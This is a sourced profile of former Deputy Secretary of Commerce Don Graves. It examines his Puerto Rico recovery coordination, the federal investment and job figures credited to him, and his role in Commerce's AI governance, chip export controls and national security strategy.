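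Beforehand, Graves and his colleagues had asked each federal agency to propose work it could finish within six to 12 months. Each proposal needed an objective, a way to measure it and a target, and the agency was supposed to design it with its counterpart in the Puerto Rican government. Graves said in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves* that the aim was to spot commitments that were falling behind. He also admitted that slow federal payments had held back the island's recovery, a problem that Hurricane Fiona had just exposed.

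The process produced 57 commitments across 17 agencies, covering jobs and training, infrastructure, business growth, and government and data. About a year later, 46 were complete, Graves said in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves Elevate Summit*. The department's final count was 52 completed commitments, or 91 percent.

That is a good completion rate, but the commitments varied widely in size. The Department of Agriculture promised to hire four people to help towns apply for federal money. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and its partners promised temporary power plants and repairs that would add 600 to 700 megawatts to the electricity supply. The Army Corps of Engineers promised to award contracts for major flood-control projects, which it could do years before the projects protected anyone. Another commitment was a $6.7 million grant for job training, but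 Graves described it in his speech that day as already awarded.

Coordination probably helped most where several agencies had to approve or pay for the same work. FEMA, for example, agreed to judge the benefits of electricity-grid projects across the whole island, which was meant to speed up approvals. But the Department of Energy led the wider grid work, and the Commerce Department acknowledged in its closing account that Puerto Rico's electric system still "isn't functional."

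Graves was closer to the improvements in economic data because the Census Bureau is part of Commerce. The bureau gave Puerto Rico a dedicated team and in 2024 opened a center there where researchers can use confidential federal data. These were modest gains that local officials could use in planning.

### The $140 billion and the 100,000 jobs

According to Graves's speaker biography, the Puerto Rico effort "resulted in more than $140 billion in federal investment and 100,000 new jobs." Both numbers had appeared in the White House's *During Visit, Vice President Kamala Harris to Highlight Biden-Harris Administration's Historic Investments* (2024), where they covered the period since Biden took office in January 2021, 15 months before he gave Graves the role.

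The $140 billion is the total of federal obligations, which are legal commitments to pay. The White House took it from USAspending.gov, a database that includes benefit payments to individuals as well as grants and contracts. The total probably includes a lot of routine spending, such as Social Security, that no coordinator had to arrange. In its closing account, the department gave a lower figure of "over $100 billion" without explaining the difference.

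Much less had reached rebuilding projects. In his speech a year after the White House meeting, Graves said the Puerto Rican government and nonprofit groups had received over $20 billion for reconstruction. In March 2024, the FEMA-funded projects under construction were worth $1.39 billion. The White House's *Puerto Rico IIA State Fact Sheet* (2024) lists $3.1 billion of public investment in clean energy, infrastructure and manufacturing under Biden by that December. These figures cover different kinds of spending, so they do not disprove the $140 billion. But "investment" is a misleading word for the whole amount, and Congress and the agencies had much more to do with it than Graves did.

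The jobs figure holds up better as a count. Puerto Rico had 851,100 jobs in January 2021 and 956,400 in January 2024, an increase of 105,300. By January 2025 the number was 958,800, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Puerto Rico Economy at a Glance*. The difficulty is when those jobs appeared. These are the annual averages in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2025):

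| Year | Average number of jobs | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 835,200 | |
| 2021 | 879,800 | +44,600 |
| 2022 | 925,500 | +45,700 |
| 2023 | 943,700 | +18,200 |
| 2024 | 952,000 | +8,300 |

More than three-quarters of the increase had come by 2022, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The agencies announced their commitments only in December of that year. Average employment then rose by 26,500 over two years, and the growth slowed each year.

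Federal rebuilding money very likely accounts for some of the new jobs. Construction employment rose by 7,800, or 28 percent, between January 2021 and January 2024. But most of that money would have gone to Puerto Rico even without a coordinator, so Graves's own effect on employment was probably a small fraction of 100,000 jobs.

As in Detroit, he had no large fund of his own and had to persuade other agencies to act. He can reasonably take credit for getting 17 of them to agree with the Puerto Rican government on specific tasks and for tracking the results. By the department's count, five of the 57 commitments were unfinished when he left office on January 20, 2025, at the end of Biden's term.

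## AI, semiconductors and export controls at Commerce, and his work since 2025

During Graves's term, the Commerce Department became one of the main federal agencies dealing with AI. Its powers were spread across separate offices, which these officials headed for most of that time:

| Office | Head | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Laurie Locascio | Writes voluntary standards and guidance, and tests AI systems |
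| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Alan Estevez | Restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| CHIPS Program Office, within NIST | Michael Schmidt | Awards subsidies to companies that build chip factories in the United States |

NIST does not regulate AI companies, so its guidance is voluntary. But BIS can block a sale and punish a company that goes ahead anyway. In 2023 the department imposed a $300 million penalty for export violations, its largest of that kind.

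Graves headed none of these offices. By 2024 he chaired the department's AI Governance Board, which dealt with the department's own use of AI, not with the industry. The board planned to meet four times a year and could comment on policies, but chief AI officer Brian Epley, a more junior official, had the final say, as he explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10* (Epley, 2024). Epley also called AI governance "a broadly unfunded requirement," and the lack of funding made it hard for the department to check that its staff used AI responsibly.

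Graves came closer to policymaking by leading a group on threats from new technologies, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. In his foreword to the Commerce Department's *The Decisive Decade* (2024), he wrote that officials from several bureaus received intelligence briefings and tried to agree on a common response. The foreword is the clearest record of his own part in the department's AI work, though he gave no example of anything the group decided.

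### What he told senators in 2021

Graves first addressed these subjects in written answers that the Senate Commerce Committee published after his confirmation hearing. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked how he would work with companies and experts on AI standards. He promised to strengthen NIST's work with researchers and to "lead development of technical standards for trustworthy AI." Blackburn had mentioned AI's challenges as well as its benefits, but Graves wrote mostly about keeping the United States ahead in setting standards and named no specific danger.

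Other senators wanted promises about the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that can receive controlled American goods and technology only under license. Ted Cruz asked whether the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE should stay on it, and Rick Scott asked the same about the drone maker DJI. Graves told both that he currently had "no reason to believe" any listed organization should come off, but he wanted a briefing before committing. Raimondo had also declined to commit, according to Cruz. Graves was firmer about Huawei's equipment, which he called a threat to the security of the United States and its allies.

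He also told Scott that technology was "a central domain" of US competition with China, and that China wanted to displace the United States as the leader in advanced research and the industries of the future. He called the consequences of letting that happen "simply unacceptable."

His most detailed answer was about chips. Congress had authorized grants for chip factories a few months earlier but had not yet funded them. Graves wrote that if it did, the department would support new factories for the most advanced chips, more capacity for memory chips, and older plants, so that the country kept its 12 percent share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity. The department would also work with the Pentagon and industry to set up a national research center.

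Congress provided the money in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the program broadly followed this outline. Graves was mostly describing what the law already allowed, so his answer shows that he understood the program but is not evidence that he designed it. In December 2024 the department still said that the United States made 10 percent of the world's chips and none of the most advanced ones. Chip factories take years to build, so these figures are not yet a fair test of the subsidies.

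### The chip rules and the AI Safety Institute

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced broad controls meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips and to build supercomputers. Estevez explained them to the public at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* from CSIS, another Washington think tank. A further rule in January 2025 set controls on AI chips worldwide.

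The January rule gave companies a year to comply. Cruz said it would "crush American semiconductor leadership," while Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it "national security 101." Raimondo expected the next administration to make changes, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025).

The department also set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST to measure what advanced AI models can do and what risks they pose. A national security memorandum later made the institute the center of the government's testing of such models, according to the Commerce Department.

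Estevez and Raimondo publicly represented the export rules. Graves defended export controls in speeches, but that does not show that he shaped these rules. He should not get credit for the institute's work either.

### His speeches on AI

Graves said little in public about the dangers of advanced AI. When he did discuss risk, he talked mostly about bias and civil rights, or about trustworthy AI in general terms.

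In the spring of 2022 he spoke at a symposium on AI and the economy, organized by Stanford University and FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies technology in finance. He wanted to address AI's risks before, during and after a product's release. His examples were models that decide who gets consumer credit and AI in medical imaging that might serve people of color badly. Both fit with his earlier work on access to finance. In *Remarks by U.S. Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*, he also cited an estimate that the American economy could be $8 trillion larger by 2050 without racial disparities. That estimate covers health, education, incarceration and employment, so it does not measure the harm from biased AI.

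His fullest statement came on January 26, 2023, when NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. In *Remarks by Hon. Don Graves, Deputy Secretary, US Department of Commerce* (2023), Graves said the framework's "true value will depend upon its actual use." He asked whether small companies could apply it, whether executives as well as engineers would use it, and whether other countries would build it into their own standards. He said the key question was whether it would lead to more trustworthy AI.

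These were good questions to ask about a voluntary guide. Graves left them for the audience and NIST to answer, although he backed NIST's promise to develop ways of measuring whether the framework worked. He called the possible effects of AI enormous, "both positive and negative," without saying what the negative ones might be. Neither speech covered the possibility of people losing control of AI systems or the use of AI to build weapons.

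After that, he mostly mentioned AI as one of several technologies in which the United States had to stay ahead of China. Five days after the NIST event, he told a technology industry group that the country would build its lead "not with silver bullets, but step-by-step," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Commerce Official Calls for Partnerships with Global Allies in Tech Race* (2023). In Tokyo that September, he described a "high-stakes, must-win technology competition" between democracies and authoritarian states (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves at Temple University Japan*). He used the phrase again in Washington the following January.

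A country that believes it must win a race has a reason to move fast, while companies that follow the NIST framework are meant to stop and check for problems. Graves supported both the race and the framework but did not explain what the government should do when they conflict.

### His speeches on chips and export controls

Graves said more about export controls, particularly those on Russia. In July 2022, five months after the invasion of Ukraine, he said that 37 countries had joined the American controls and that Russia's chip imports had fallen by 74 percent. He said in CSIS's *Partnership for Prosperity* (2022) that this was "having exactly the desired effect."

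Two years after the invasion, Graves described a harder problem, the networks that were getting around the controls. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves at the BIS Update*, he said officials were using customs codes to trace them. The coalition had grown to 39 partners, but BIS had also put more than 900 foreign companies on the Entity List for supporting Russia, nearly 250 of them outside Russia. In December 2024, the department acknowledged that Russian drones in Ukraine contained American-branded parts. The controls probably made chips harder and more expensive for Russia to get, but Graves's 2022 verdict was premature.

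In the same 2022 speech, Graves welcomed ASML's $200 million expansion in Wilton, Connecticut. ASML, a Dutch company whose machines are used to make advanced chips, expected the expansion to create 1,000 jobs, and Graves had joined its chief executive in Amsterdam for the announcement. He said such investments "don't happen automatically" and need a concerted federal effort. But Congress had not yet funded the chip subsidies, and he did not say what the government had done to attract ASML's investment.

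### The mission to Korea and Japan

From September 20 to 26, 2023, Graves led 15 American cybersecurity companies on a trade mission to South Korea and Japan. In Seoul he also met clean-technology investors and the Korean chip industry's association, and discussed export control enforcement with officials, according to the Commerce Department's *Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves Concludes Cybersecurity Trade Mission*. In Tokyo he raised export control enforcement again, and the companies met Japanese businesses and lawmakers from the ruling party, according to the Commerce Department's *Summary Readout of Deputy Secretary Don Graves' Travel to Tokyo*.

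His biography for the National Fair Housing Alliance describes this as "trade missions" to deepen partnerships on "semiconductors, AI, cybersecurity, and clean technology." The department described one mission, on cybersecurity. Chips and clean technology came up in side meetings. The department's two accounts mention AI only in a quotation from Graves's Tokyo speech, where he listed it among other technologies.

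In Tokyo, Graves said the delegation included 15 companies, but in a speech the following January he said 25. Neither of the department's accounts mentions any sale, investment or agreement that came out of the trip, so its results are hard to judge.

### "The Decisive Decade"

Graves's largest project in this area was the department's first national security strategy. In Tokyo he promised it for later in 2023. On January 9, 2024, he said it would come in the "weeks ahead," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce to Unveil National Security Strategy Soon, Graves Says* (2024). The department published it on December 16, 2024, five weeks before he left office, and he presented it the same day at a CNAS event.

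The strategy covers technology, military threats, cybersecurity, supply chains and the environment. Its most useful passages are about the limits of export controls. The Commerce Department wrote that delaying an adversary's military modernization and making it more expensive "will often be the realistic measures of success," and it did not expect to keep technology from China forever.

It also warned that if China can buy a similar product elsewhere, an American ban costs American companies money and does little for security. Continuing to sell China older technology might even weaken its efforts to develop its own. This reasoning supports strict limits on the best chips and looser ones on older chips, but the department did not say which chips would fall into each group.

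The department pointed out that under Biden it had added more than 70 percent of the names on the Entity List. That figure shows how much more BIS was doing, but not whether the listings worked. The bureau also had far more trade to watch, as exports under its licenses had risen 176 percent since 2010, compared with 58 percent for American exports as a whole.

The strategy has less on AI. It assigns the AI Safety Institute to develop tests for advanced models and encourage a private industry of trusted evaluators. The institute was also supposed to help keep the United States ahead and stop adversaries from misusing American AI. The department wrote only that BIS was "accelerating efforts" to develop export controls for AI. The bureau issued its worldwide rule less than a month later. The technology chapter sets no deadlines or numerical targets, so it would be difficult to tell whether the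 department had met its goals.

According to his biography, Graves "authored" the strategy, but it would be more accurate to say that he led the work. He signed the foreword and had promoted the project for more than a year. He was clearly close to the text, since several sentences from his 2024 speech to the BIS conference reappear in it almost word for word. But he also thanked colleagues across the department, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council for helping to develop the strategy.

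The strategy probably lost much of its influence because of the delay. It was meant to guide the department in carrying out Biden's 2022 national security strategy, but Donald Trump had won the election by the time it came out. The department could only call on the next administration to follow through, as Inside Trade reported in *Commerce national security strategy calls for more cooperation with allies* (2024). Graves may have had a more lasting effect by reorganizing the Office of Intelligence to serve all of the department's bureaus, a change that he said Congress had recently approved.

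### Since January 2025

The new administration soon changed some of the policies that Graves had defended. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the worldwide rule on AI chips, as Raimondo had half expected. In June, her successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

By late 2026 the department also faced criticism over how it enforced the remaining controls. That November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported allegations by some former officials that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling under Lutnick.

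Graves was a fellow at Georgetown University in spring 2025, where he led a discussion group called "Politics, Policy and the Realities of Trying to Deliver for the American People." That August, he was interviewed for more than an hour for the U.S. Naval War College's *Economic and National Security at the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025) about how economic agencies contribute to national security.

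He also founded the consulting firm Highland Creek Advisors and is its managing partner. The firm offers strategic advice and help with partnerships, and its description of its work does not mention AI. Graves connects his ideas about economic opportunity to his family's history in Highland Beach, Maryland, a historic Black community.

Highland Creek Advisors says Graves "helped lead the design and implementation" of four major laws, including the American Rescue Plan and the CHIPS and Science Act. A role in design is doubtful for at least the American Rescue Plan, which Biden signed on March 11, 2021, two months before the Senate confirmed Graves. Congress had also authorized the chip grants before he arrived, although the 2022 act funded and expanded the program. A role in implementation is more plausible, since the department he helped manage spent money under both laws.

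In 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group that fights housing discrimination, listed Graves as a speaker at its Responsible AI Symposium. He had raised the problem of biased credit models four years earlier. His symposium biography covers his record in government but not his views on AI regulation or on what his successors have done.
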